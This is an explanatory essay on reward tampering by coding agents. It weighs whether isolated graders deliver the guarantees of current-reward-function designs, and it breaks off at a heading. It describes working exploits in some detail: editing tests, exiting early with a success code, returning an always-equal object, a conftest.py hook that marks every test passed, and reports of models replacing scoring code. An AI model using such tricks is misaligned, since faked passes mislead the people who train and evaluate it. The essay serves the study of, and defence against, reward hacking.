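# Do graders that a coding agent cannot reach deliver the guarantee of current-reward-function designs?

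## Coding agents, graders and three ways to earn reward without doing the task

Reward tampering occurs in reinforcement learning when an AI system earns reward by interfering with the process that computes it, instead of by doing its task. For years the problem was mostly theoretical. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues judged in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. Coding agents have since changed that. They write and run programs, and other programs score their work. METR, which evaluates new AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) a model that replaced the scoring code with a version that always awarded a perfect score.

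Reinforcement learning trains an agent, the system that chooses what to do, by trial and reward. The agent takes a series of actions in an environment, and a reward function turns the resulting state of that environment into a number. Training adjusts the agent so that the sum of these numbers over an attempt tends to grow. The designer therefore has to build both an agent that is good at getting reward and a reward process under which getting reward means getting the task done. Tampering is a problem with the reward process. The designer has an intended reward function, but the agent receives the output of the implemented reward function, the actual mechanism that computes reward, which is usually a program on some computer. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that designers commonly assume the agent's actions cannot affect this mechanism. That assumption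 holds in a sealed simulation but can fail once the agent acts in the real world.

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools. It reads the instructions and the files it needs, runs commands, looks at the results and continues, often for many steps, until it stops. The files it hands over for grading are its submission. A grader scores the submission. For a coding agent, the grader is usually a program together with its tests and expected answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that software suits automatic grading because the basic questions are whether the code runs and the tests pass.

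A benchmark uses the score to measure how good the agent is, without updating the model, while training uses the score as the reward. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, a training program updates the model using stored finished attempts and their rewards, and the updated model makes the next attempts. METR stresses the difference between evaluation and training, since a model that cheats on one of METR's evaluations receives no reward for doing so. METR takes the cheating as evidence of habits that the model learned earlier, during training, when cheating was rewarded.

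### One small task, from instructions to score

Suppose the instructions ask for a file, median.py, with a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries. The agent works on a machine, often a container, which is an isolated software environment with its own files and programs. It writes the function, tries it on a few lists and stops, leaving median.py as its submission.

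The grader has a test file:

```
from median import median

def test_odd():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2

def test_even():
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5

def test_single():
    assert median([7]) == 7
```

The numbers 2, 2.5 and 7 on the right are the expected answers. A test runner, in this case the common Python tool pytest, loads the test file. The test file loads the submission, calls the function on each list and compares the result with the expected answer. The runner then reports the results as printed lines ("3 passed") and an exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends and that is zero if all went well. A short script reads the exit code and records a score of 1 or 0.

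Real training tasks look much like this. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, each coding task is a folder with instructions, a description of the machine and a test script. When the agent finishes, the system uploads the tests to the agent's machine, runs them on whatever state the agent left there, and returns a reward of 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise.

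The score on the median task thus depends on the test file, the expected answers, the test runner, the machine, the submission and the report, though the designer intends only the submission to affect it. The machine is the easiest to overlook, because it includes the Python interpreter, the installed libraries and every small utility that the grading script calls. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, describe a case in which an agent replaced a download utility. When the test setup later called that utility, the replacement installed a doctored test runner that reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task. They count anything that the agent can reach and the verdict depends on as a path from the agent's work to its score, and they find that agents have already used every such path: tests, tools, files and reports.

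### Three ways to score 1 without a working function

**Reward-function tampering** means improperly changing the mechanism that computes the reward. On the median task, the agent writes a function that always returns 0 and then edits the test file so that every expected answer is 0. The runner still reports the results accurately, but the tests are no longer the ones the designer wrote. Replacing the runner with a program that always prints "3 passed" is also reward-function tampering, and so is the replacement of scoring code that METR found.

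**Reward-input tampering** means improperly changing the information that the reward function receives while leaving the function intact. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. In the median task, the agent can put one instruction at the top of median.py that immediately ends the running program with exit code zero. The runner loads the test file, which loads the submission, so the process stops before any test has run. The agent hasn't changed the tests or the script. The script works correctly, but it records a score of 1 because the exit code falsely indicates that the tests passed.

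**Specification gaming** means earning reward from an intact function with accurate inputs, because the function rewards the wrong thing. Here the agent submits a lookup table that returns 2 for the list [3, 1, 2], 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2], 7 for [7], and nothing useful for any other list. All three tests really do pass. The fault is in the tests, which are usually called weak tests because code can pass them without doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar gap in a 2025 account of cheating in its agent evaluations, where the evaluator may want the issue fixed but the grading function only checks that the code passes the unit tests. In one of its examples, a model had to repair a bug that made an assertion (a built-in check) fail, and it disabled the assertion instead.

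To write the lookup table, the agent must learn the three lists and their answers from somewhere. If the instructions contain them as examples, it needs no special access. If it finds them by reading a test file that the designer meant to hide, it has broken into the grader but changed nothing there, and the report is still accurate. By the definitions above, this is still specification gaming, although better protection of the file would have prevented it.

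Writers classify these behaviours differently. "Reward hacking" is the common umbrella term, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divided it into gaming, which exploits a flaw in the reward function, and tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. Krakovna and colleagues list tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering from gaming in general but concede that input tampering is a special kind of gaming. Experiments often use one label for everything. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts a run as reward hacking if the agent hard-codes an answer or modifies the test files, even when the submitted solution is correct. A single label works well enough for counting misbehaviour but is less useful for judging a grader, since locking the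 test files stops the agent from modifying them but not from hard-coding an answer.

### Why a submission that is a program blurs the distinction

Unlike an essay or a chess move, the median function has to run to be graded, and it runs in the same process as the tests that check it. Houlamy and colleagues call execution the difficult part of grading because the agent keeps acting through its code after it has stopped working.

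In a fourth submission, the agent's function returns an object that counts as equal to anything. Python lets programmers define what "==" means for a new kind of object. When the test compares the result with 2, Python runs the object's own equality method, which returns True, and the test passes. METR caught OpenAI's model o3 doing this on a task that compared large arrays of numbers.

All three labels could apply to this trick. It looks like reward-function tampering because the comparison is part of how the grader computes the score, and the agent has supplied its own version of it. It also looks like input tampering because the test file and the runner are exactly as the designer left them, and a misleading value has come in from outside. And if the reward function is whatever the test file literally checks, namely that "==" returns True, then the submission has met the condition fairly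 and this is specification gaming. Which label fits depends on where one draws the line between the reward function and its inputs. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) similarly notes that tampering with measurements counts as gaming or as reward tampering depending on how precisely the developers defined the reward.

One submission can also combine these types. In another METR case, the task was to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, and the grader checked both the answer and the running time. The submission by o3 searched the running program's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the routine appeared to take almost no time. The answer was correct, but the agent had not computed it, and the recorded time was false. A designer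 would have had to fix both faults to repair the grader.

### Taking away the ability, or taking away the reason

The obvious remedy is isolation, meaning any arrangement that keeps the agent from reading or changing the grader while it works. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, for example, the grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source files and runs it under a user account that cannot write to the reward file or read the expected outputs. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a training system that, for tasks on existing code, copies the agent's changes to a second, newly created machine and grades them there.

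Read access to a grader matters as well as write access. METR found that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function as on a broader set of software tasks. METR gives the visible scoring code as one possible cause, but also notes that the research tasks may have been harder and that the software around the model was different, so the figure does not isolate the effect of visibility.

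A grader that a coding agent cannot reach looks like a reward function that the agent cannot change. In current-reward-function optimization, an agent scores predicted futures with the reward function it has now, even if that function might later change. Theorists have shown that, under certain assumptions, such an agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function. Does an isolated grader provide the same guarantee?

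Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. This definition does not depend on what the agent feels or wants. Isolation targets the first condition, the agent's ability to cause the event, while current-reward-function optimization targets the second. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter present their method as an alternative to protecting the reward function, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences.

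The two approaches differ on the median task when isolation fails. Suppose an agent plans ahead to maximise the score it will receive, and isolation keeps it from writing to the test file. It gains nothing by planning an edit. But if an administrator sets the file's permissions wrongly, an edit could earn the agent a score of 1, so it has a reason to make one. An agent that judges the same plan by today's test file gains nothing from the edit even when it can write to the file, because the function would still return 0 for [3, 1, 2] and today's test would still fail it. Isolation has the practical advantage that it can be used with any model, however its developers trained it, whereas in 2021 Everitt and colleagues still described turning their design principles into practical, scalable algorithms as a next step.

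NIST found that five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, even though the scoring system restores the original files before grading. o4-mini did so most often, with eight instances across 498 tasks. None of the models' edits worked. However, o4-mini did pass five tasks by fitting its code to the tests without a general repair, which restoring the test files does not prevent. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports some form of cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

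Neither approach stops a submission that ends the program early with exit code zero. Locking the test file doesn't help, because the submission never touches that file. Judging the future by today's reward function doesn't help either, because today's script records a score of 1 when it receives a zero. Everitt and colleagues treat false inputs as a separate problem with separate remedies. A grader that can evaluate the agent's code only by running it is exposed to that problem, however well its own files are protected.

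## What current-reward-function designs promise, and on what assumptions

Everitt and colleagues published the main result on current-reward-function optimization in 2019 and revised it in 2021. They drew each design as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows what an agent has no reason to influence.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Squares in the diagram stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means that the node it leaves may causally affect the node it enters. A dotted arrow into a square marks information that the agent has when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop. Each circle and diamond has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values at the nodes pointing to it. The agent chooses a rule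 for each square, and the rule can use only the information marked by the dotted arrows into that square.

Influencing a node X can be an instrumental goal only if the agent can affect X and X can affect its reward, so arrows must lead from a decision to X and on to a reward. Everitt and colleagues use a further rule for nodes that matter only as information. If every path from X to a reward runs through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence X is to make it more informative about something else. For example, someone who reads a thermometer to choose a coat has a reason to wipe fog off it but no reason to push its needle up.

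A diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. A missing arrow rules out a direct effect of one thing on another, whereas an arrow means only that there may be one. Suppose a reward function already gives the highest possible reward in every state. The diagram still has a path from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward, yet the agent can gain nothing by changing the function. Even a proof of absence doesn't hold for the real machine if the designer left out an arrow for an effect that exists there.

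### A decision process with a changeable reward function

The Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step t, the world is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. The next state depends only on S_t and A_t. The agent receives a reward in each state and tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards up to a last step m.

In the usual model, nothing can change the rule that assigns rewards. Everitt and colleagues make this rule part of the world. They write Θ_t for the reward function implemented at step t, so the agent observes the reward R(S_t; Θ_t). A fixed Θ_* stands for the intended reward function, and R(S_t; Θ_*) is the reward the designer meant to give. The next implemented function, Θ_{t+1}, depends on Θ_t, Θ_*, the state and the agent's action, so it can change because the agent interfered or because the user corrected a mistake.

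Only some changes to the reward function are tampering. The designer assumes that the implemented function will come to match the intended one under certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. The agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't specify which part of the world is the reward function or which changes to it are legitimate, so someone has to decide both before we can tell whether an agent has tampered.

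The agent's first action can now affect the next reward along two paths:

```
A_1 → S_2 → R_2     the agent changes the world
A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2     the agent changes the reward function
```

Users care about the state of the world, so the agent should earn its reward along the upper path. Claim 1 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximises observed reward, may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. The word "may" is needed because a path in a diagram can establish only that such a goal is possible.

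The running example is a small grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine what the objects are worth once they are in a goal area:

```
reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)
```

The settings are tiles on the grid, and a setting flips when the agent stands on its tile. The user occupies another tile, and visiting it sets both settings to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game begins with the wrong function, which rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The designer requires that the agent not walk around the user or step on the settings.

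An optimal standard agent changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds are both worth +1, then collects both. With one of each in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 at every step, while the intended reward function would give 0.

### Scoring the future with the present function

Let k be the time at which the agent makes a decision. A standard agent and a current-reward-function agent maximise the expected values of different sums:

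```
standard:   R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + ... + R(S_m; Θ_m)
current:    R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k)     + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k)     + ... + R(S_m; Θ_k)
```

The objective changes from the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) to the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), with t running from k+1 to m in both. In the simplest version, the agent uses a model to predict the states that would follow from each plan, scores every predicted state with Θ_k, and picks the plan with the highest expected total. If a plan includes rewriting the reward function, the agent still scores that plan with Θ_k, so the rewriting itself earns nothing. The agent would often score higher if Θ_k gave larger rewards, but Θ_k is already set when the agent acts, so no action can change it.

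For this, the agent must be able to give its reward function a hypothetical state and get a number back, which Everitt and colleagues call query access in their 2019 article for a general audience. Designers of code graders often withhold this access because an agent that can consult the tests can also write a lookup table that passes them.

The same article reports a small experiment on a variant of the grid, in which the agent changes what earns reward by pushing a word around. The reward function starts out correct and rewards diamonds, but there are more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper. The current-reward-function agent didn't tamper, and it earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. It used no predictive model, but learned separate estimates for the number of rocks and the number of diamonds in the goal area, and acted on whichever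 estimate matched what the current function rewarded. This shortcut is easy when a function can reward only two things. Everitt and colleagues expected most algorithms that plan with a model of the world to be easy to convert to this design, and thought that algorithms without such a model might be harder to convert.

### Planning for a change of goal, or ignoring it

An agent that always follows its present reward function can undo its own work. If the function changes from rewarding rocks to rewarding diamonds, the agent first pushes rocks into the goal area and later pushes them out to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is time-inconsistent, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents by whether they consider time-inconsistency (TI) when they plan.

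A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. The diagram for such an agent treats it as a different player at each step, each with its own reward function. To find the best action, the agent works backwards from the end. It computes what the last player would do under each possible function, then what the player before would do given that answer, and so on to the present. But this foresight opens a new path to reward:

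```
A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → reward for S_3, scored with Θ_1
```

If the agent changes its reward function, it changes what it will do next and therefore which states come about. Its present function scores those states, so the agent may still have a reason to influence its future reward function. The argument that it can only have a reason to keep its present function rests on three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the diagram.

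1. The implemented reward function is *private*. It doesn't directly affect the state of the world and makes a difference only through the agent's actions. If other parties can inspect the function, the agent may have a reason to change it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.
2. The reward functions are *uninformative* about how the world will change. Given the present state and action, knowing the implemented functions so far doesn't help to predict the next state: P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, Θ_1, ..., Θ_t) = P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t). Where this fails, the agent may change its function in order to learn something from the user's reaction.
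3. The reward functions are *state-based*. The reward for a step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is in place then. A function that paid a bonus for having a particular successor would give the agent a reason to install that successor.

Claim 2 is that, under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its implemented reward function is to preserve it. Preserving it still allows the agent to accept a new function, as long as whatever is optimal under the new one is also optimal under the old one.

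On the grid, an optimal TI-considering agent gathers rocks and leaves its reward function's settings alone, but it avoids the user so that the function won't be corrected. Avoiding the correction violates one of the designer's conditions, and Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates to the reward function as a form of reward tampering. The result therefore removes this kind of agent's reason to replace its reward function, but can leave it with a reason to defend a faulty one.

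A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its present reward function will determine all its future actions, although its later actions will actually follow whatever function it has then. Because its plan leaves out the effect of Θ_2 on A_2, the path above disappears. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the implemented reward function, provided the function is private and state-based. The claim doesn't need the second assumption above, because the agent plans as though its later decisions won't use later reward functions as evidence.

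An optimal TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. This outcome depends on the layout of the grid. A wall blocks the way to the agent's right and the user stands directly below, so the short route to the rocks crosses the user's tile, and the user corrects the agent on its way there. The agent is indifferent to the correction, so it has no reason to seek it. If the user stood in a far corner, the same agent would keep gathering rocks.

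An agent that treats the intended reward function as unknown, and the user's feedback as evidence about it, does have a reason to seek correction. Everitt and colleagues analyse this alternative, which they call direct learning. On the grid, a direct learning agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's update is trustworthy. However, the designer must correctly specify how feedback relates to the intended function, and the agent's reason to learn more could lead it to interrogate its user by force.

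The choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The learning algorithm may partly determine which kind of design an agent has. SARSA learns from the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning learns from the best action the agent could take. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may naturally be TI-considering and Q-learning TI-ignoring.

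### How the design developed

The idea predates the diagrams. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite brings more utility than leaving the code as it is. The program may even change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues, citing the 2007 version, suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward-function tampering. But a typical utility function for this program is the expected sum of the rewards it receives as inputs, so a provable way of raising those inputs would count as an improvement even if it benefited no one.

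In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey proposed replacing the sum of received rewards with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and called such an agent an observation-utility maximiser. The agent can also be uncertain which utility function is right and weight the candidates by their probability. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) discusses a way of valuing the future that is equivalent to the TI-considering design.

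*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest comparison. In its model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and its next utility function at every step. One example is a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it sends that command depends on how it values the future.

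A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. Its best choice is to send the command, because utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so a constant utility of 1 gives the largest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), where γ < 1 is the discount factor. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that it will keep choosing actions in the same way. Self-modification doesn't change the value it computes, so it may or may not send the command, and it may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function but predicts that a modified successor would act differently. It doesn't send the command, because a successor that assigns utility 1 to every position would play worse chess.

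The theorem about realistic agents is that if the first policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions) is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in the situations that actually arise. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopts a successor that would act suboptimally by the original utility function after some possible observation. Keeping the first policy would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one. Since the agent gives every observation some probability, keeping the first policy has the higher expected value, so an optimal agent wouldn't have adopted the successor. Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal agent leaves itself unmodified. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

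The realistic agent is the TI-considering agent under an earlier name, and the ignorant agent values the future the way a TI-ignoring agent does. The 2016 paper treated indifference to modification as a hazard, since an indifferent agent may break its own circuits. But in 2021 Everitt and colleagues valued it as the property that lets a user correct the agent.

Researchers often call it *wireheading* when an agent stimulates its own reward, after experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button for stimulation and forgot to eat. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski divides the problem in two. The easy problem is that standard reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to hack whatever supplies their reward. Observation-utility agents avoid this by assessing plans with their current utility function instead of predicting what the function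 will output. Demski prefers this design to punishing known hacks, because designers can't list every hack in advance and the agent keeps getting smarter. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) also treats the easy problem as solved by this change of design.

The hard problem arises when the utility function has to represent what a human wants. The designer must then define how much the human likes a plan, and an agent can usually manipulate this, for example by influencing the human. In the 2021 paper's terms, the easy problem is tampering with the reward function, and the hard problem is tampering with the feedback that trains it. Claims 2 and 3 solve the easy problem. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence corrections to its reward function, but the design doesn't help anyone make good corrections.

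### Limits of the result

None of the first three claims guarantees that the agent's inputs are accurate. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2016 that their theorem doesn't stop the chess agent from altering the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied agents that can use a "delusion box" to control everything they observe. The box undermined three of the four kinds of agent they considered, including the reinforcement learner, and only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected. Claims 6 to 9 of the 2021 paper concern false inputs.

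Everitt and colleagues state that their designs don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. An agent with a badly specified function will pursue it faithfully, as the TI-considering agent does when it gathers rocks. They also don't claim that the three assumptions generally hold in practice. They recommend judging case by case how far a system departs from these assumptions and what the consequences are.

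Everitt and colleagues model online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns while it acts in the environment where its rewards arise. They expect many of their results to carry over "in some form" to offline training, where gathering data and learning from it are separate phases, but they leave the details to later work. This leaves open how the results apply to coding agents trained with a system such as LEGO-RL, which updates its model from stored attempts.

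The other limit concerns what training produces. Researchers distinguish *outer alignment*, whether the training process rewards the right thing, from *inner alignment*, whether a trained model with goals of its own pursues that thing. The 2021 paper deals only with outer alignment. Its claims describe an agent that chooses actions by the stated sum, so they don't apply to a neural network that training has left with some other goal. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report that the 2019 paper superseded, Everitt and Hutter (2018) studied ideal agents that update their beliefs perfectly. They similarly cautioned against reading too much into such results for practical agents, which don't update perfectly.

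Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities". They offer no proof or experiment to support this forecast, and isolation could still work well against agents of limited skill. Under their own design, better planning can't give an agent a reason to replace its reward function as long as the design's assumptions hold. But someone still has to make those assumptions hold on a real computer, and keeping the reward function private, so that no other party reads it and reacts to it, may itself require access controls.

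## Deciding which parts of a grading system count as the reward function

The results on current-reward-function optimization apply to a world already divided into actions, a state and a reward function. A real grader is a collection of files, programs and machines without those labels. For the median task, the obvious division treats the agent's commands as the actions, the files it leaves behind as the state, and the test file, expected answers, test runner and scoring script as the reward function. The score arrives once, at the end. With such a division, one can check whether the agent has a reason to influence the reward function and what would remove that reason.

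### Ability and incentive as two halves of a path

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask when an agent would use its decision to control some variable X. They split this into whether X is useful to control and whether the agent can control it. X has positive *value of control* if the agent could expect more reward when allowed to set X as well as choose its own actions:

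```
best expected reward,        best expected reward,
choosing actions only    <   choosing actions and X
```

Value of control measures only how useful it would be to control X, so X can have it even if the agent cannot affect X. The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The opinions users hold before they see the posts have value of control, because some opinions would lead to more clicks. The system cannot change those earlier opinions, though it can change the ones users hold after reading its posts.

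An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X only if it can change X and changing X is useful to it. Let U be the agent's total reward, and let U_{X_d} be the reward it would get if a decision d could affect the reward only by changing X. The agent has the incentive if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent knows, the expected value of U_{X_d} differs from that of U.

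In a diagram with one decision, the incentive is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to a reward. The chain is necessary because X has the same value whatever the agent decides if no arrows lead from the decision to X, and the reward is the same whatever value X has if no arrows lead from X to a reward. In either case the two expectations are equal, so the incentive is absent. The restriction to one decision matters little here, because the agent's choice of a policy for a whole attempt can count as a single decision.

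Now let X be the grader:

```
agent's actions → grader → score the agent maximises
```

Isolation cuts the first arrow. If it does so perfectly, even an ordinary reward maximiser has no reason to influence the grader. Current-reward-function optimization leaves the first arrow in place and cuts the second. (A TI-considering agent keeps the indirect path through its own later actions.)

If the grader is perfectly isolated and never changes, an ordinary agent and a current-reward-function agent rank all plans identically. The ordinary agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_t) and the current-reward-function agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_k), and these are equal when Θ is the same at every step. To that extent, an unreachable grader does deliver the guarantee.

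The isolation has to be complete, though. In Everitt and colleagues' model of tampering, the next reward function depends on the state of the world as well as on the agent's action, so an agent can also affect the grader indirectly by changing that state. The agent in Houlamy and colleagues' case did this when it replaced a download utility. An engineer who blocks writes to the test file closes one path to the grader but may leave several others open.

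Isolation also leaves the grader's value of control intact, meaning the agent would still gain from controlling it, so one wrongly set permission brings back the incentive to do so. The guarantee from isolation therefore depends on engineering rather than on the agent's objective, as it does in current-reward-function optimization, where training may not have produced the intended objective.

A sealed grader is also hard to combine with current-reward-function optimization. *REALab* (2020), a simulated platform for studying tampering, keeps feedback in registers made of blocks that the agent can disturb. Each register carries a single number. The paper lists this as a limitation, since current-reward-function optimization requires large amounts of information to pass between the agent and whatever provides the feedback. A sealed grader that returns only a score conveys just as little information.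 An agent would have to learn its own model of the grader and use that model to score predicted futures.

Changing the objective can cut paths in other ways. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to analyse agents that optimise one step at a time, with an overseer's approval replacing longer-term reward. At each step, such an agent has a control incentive only on that step's state and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent also has one on later states and rewards. A coding agent trained this way would have no reason to alter the machine early on to improve its final score, unless the overseer approved of the alteration.

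### A configuration file that rewrites the test results

All of this assumes that the agent's work is separate from the grader, which isn't true when the grader executes the submission. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs that NIST examined, is a good example because its grader at first seems well separated from the agent.

The submission is a patch, a list of changes to a project's files. The benchmark's software creates a new container, applies the patch there, restores the official test files and runs the tests, usually with pytest. A script in the container writes the results to a log. The program grading.py then searches the log for lines that begin with PASSED and a test's name, and uses them to determine whether the patch fixed the bug.

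*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ten benchmarks, describes a patch that defeats this arrangement. The patch adds a nine-line file called conftest.py to the project's top folder. Pytest automatically loads any file with that name so that projects can adjust how their tests run. The benchmark restores only the files on its list, so it leaves the new file in place. The file registers a hook (a function that pytest calls at a set moment) that runs as pytest prepares the report on each finished test. The hook changes the outcome to "passed" and deletes the failure message. The tests still run and may fail, but the log lists them as passed. The same patch succeeded on all 500 tasks without fixing any bugs.

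An agent can write this file without any access to the grader during its work, so isolation, as defined so far, has held. The influence travels through the submission:

```
patch → conftest.py → pytest's report → log → grading.py → score
```

The right label for this exploit, as for the object that counts as equal to anything, depends on where in the chain the reward function begins. Everitt and colleagues concede that their definition depends on "how part of the environment is interpreted as an implemented reward function". Wang and colleagues use more than one label for the exploit. They give it as their example of isolation failure, list the benchmark's main flaw in their overview table as trusting untrusted output, and add gaps in the evaluation logic in their detailed account. These labels roughly match three ways of drawing the reward function's boundary.

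### If the test runner belongs to the reward function

If the reward function includes pytest as it runs in the container, then the hook changed the reward function. The designer chose pytest to determine which tests pass, and in this run pytest applied a different rule. METR saw a similar case in which a model replaced the scoring code, except that there the agent made the change itself during the attempt.

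This description fits some of the other exploits in the same audit even better. In AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, the grader for a set of database tasks can pass the agent's answer to a Python function that runs text as code. Wang and colleagues wrote an answer that replaces the grader's comparison routine with one that always returns true, so every later task in the set also passes. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, a conftest.py file overwrites the parser, the program that turns test output into results.

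The SWE-bench Verified case is less clear, because its effect doesn't last. The next patch gets a new container and an unmodified pytest, while the AgentBench grader stays broken. Pytest also normally loads conftest.py, and legitimate projects rely on this. To call this file tampering, the designer has to name a rule it broke, such as one that lets configuration files affect how tests run but not what pytest reports.

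If pytest belongs to the reward function, isolation has failed to provide the guarantee. The agent can change the reward function through its submission and so change its score, which may give an ordinary reward maximiser a reason to do so. A current-reward-function agent would have no such reason if it scored the patch with pytest as it was before the hook changed it.

The obvious way to get that score is to run today's pytest on the project that contains the file, but doing so loads the hook. In the formula R(S; Θ_k), the state is separate from the reward function and cannot rewrite it during the calculation. A grader that executes its input lacks this separation. The agent would need a version of the grader that evaluates the patch without letting the hook act, and a designer who had such a version could use it to compute the scores.

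### If the reward function is the whole procedure

The reward function could instead include every step from receiving the patch to producing the score. It would then be a fixed procedure that applies the patch in a new container, runs the tests and reads the result. The patch does not alter this procedure, which will treat the next patch the same way. Under this definition, using the configuration file to earn reward is specification gaming, because the reward function is intact and its inputs are accurate.

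This is the most precise of the three descriptions. Everitt and colleagues define an implemented reward function as an object with well-defined input-output behaviour that turns information about the state into a number, and the whole procedure fits this well. It is also the right description for predicting what training will reinforce, since training uses the final number, however the procedure arrived at it.

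The guarantee now holds completely, but it gives no protection against forged reports. No path leads from the agent's actions to the reward function, so the agent has no reason to influence it. It also has no need to, because the present function already rewards a forged report. A current-reward-function agent would submit the same nine lines as an ordinary one.

Another objection, a practical one, is that this description puts the forged report in the same class as the lookup table for the median task, although the two need different repairs. Adding tests with new lists of numbers would defeat the lookup table, but not a hook that marks every test as passed.

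Redrawing the boundary of the reward function in this way works for any grader. If the agent can edit the test file, a designer can define the reward function as "run whatever the test file contains when the agent stops". That procedure is also fixed, so editing the tests becomes specification gaming and the guarantee holds again. The designer can do this without changing any code, so a guarantee about the whole procedure is no evidence that the grader is hard to cheat.

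### If the reward function is only the final comparison

On the narrowest reading, the reward function is grading.py, which takes a log and returns a score. The hook left grading.py unchanged and passed it a false log, so on this reading the hook is a case of reward-input tampering.

Everitt and colleagues' model covers this, because the input to the reward function is O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t), where Θ^O_t describes how the observation O_t relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. On SWE-bench, the observation is the log and the relevant feature is whether the repaired program behaves correctly. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, presumably including extra warnings in the log. Tampering means pushing the relationship outside the intended range, for example by making the log list failed tests as passed.

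This description has the advantage of following a physical boundary. The submission's code runs inside the container, and grading.py reads the log afterwards from outside. The description also identifies the fault, as the grader relies on a report written in a place the submission controls.

But this description makes the reward function very small. It treats pytest, which does nearly all the grading, as a kind of sensor, and that is a stretch by the theorists' own account. They distinguish a reward function from the process that supplies its inputs partly by how easy each is to query. A reward function takes a concrete string of bits and anyone can query it at will, whereas the process takes a state of the world. Pytest in a container looks more like a reward function, since anyone can run it on any patch.

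The guarantee now covers only grading.py. The agent has no reason to change the comparison, but it may still have a strong incentive to falsify the log. A current-reward-function agent would predict the falsified log that its patch produces, score that log with today's grading.py and expect a 1.

### Which description to use

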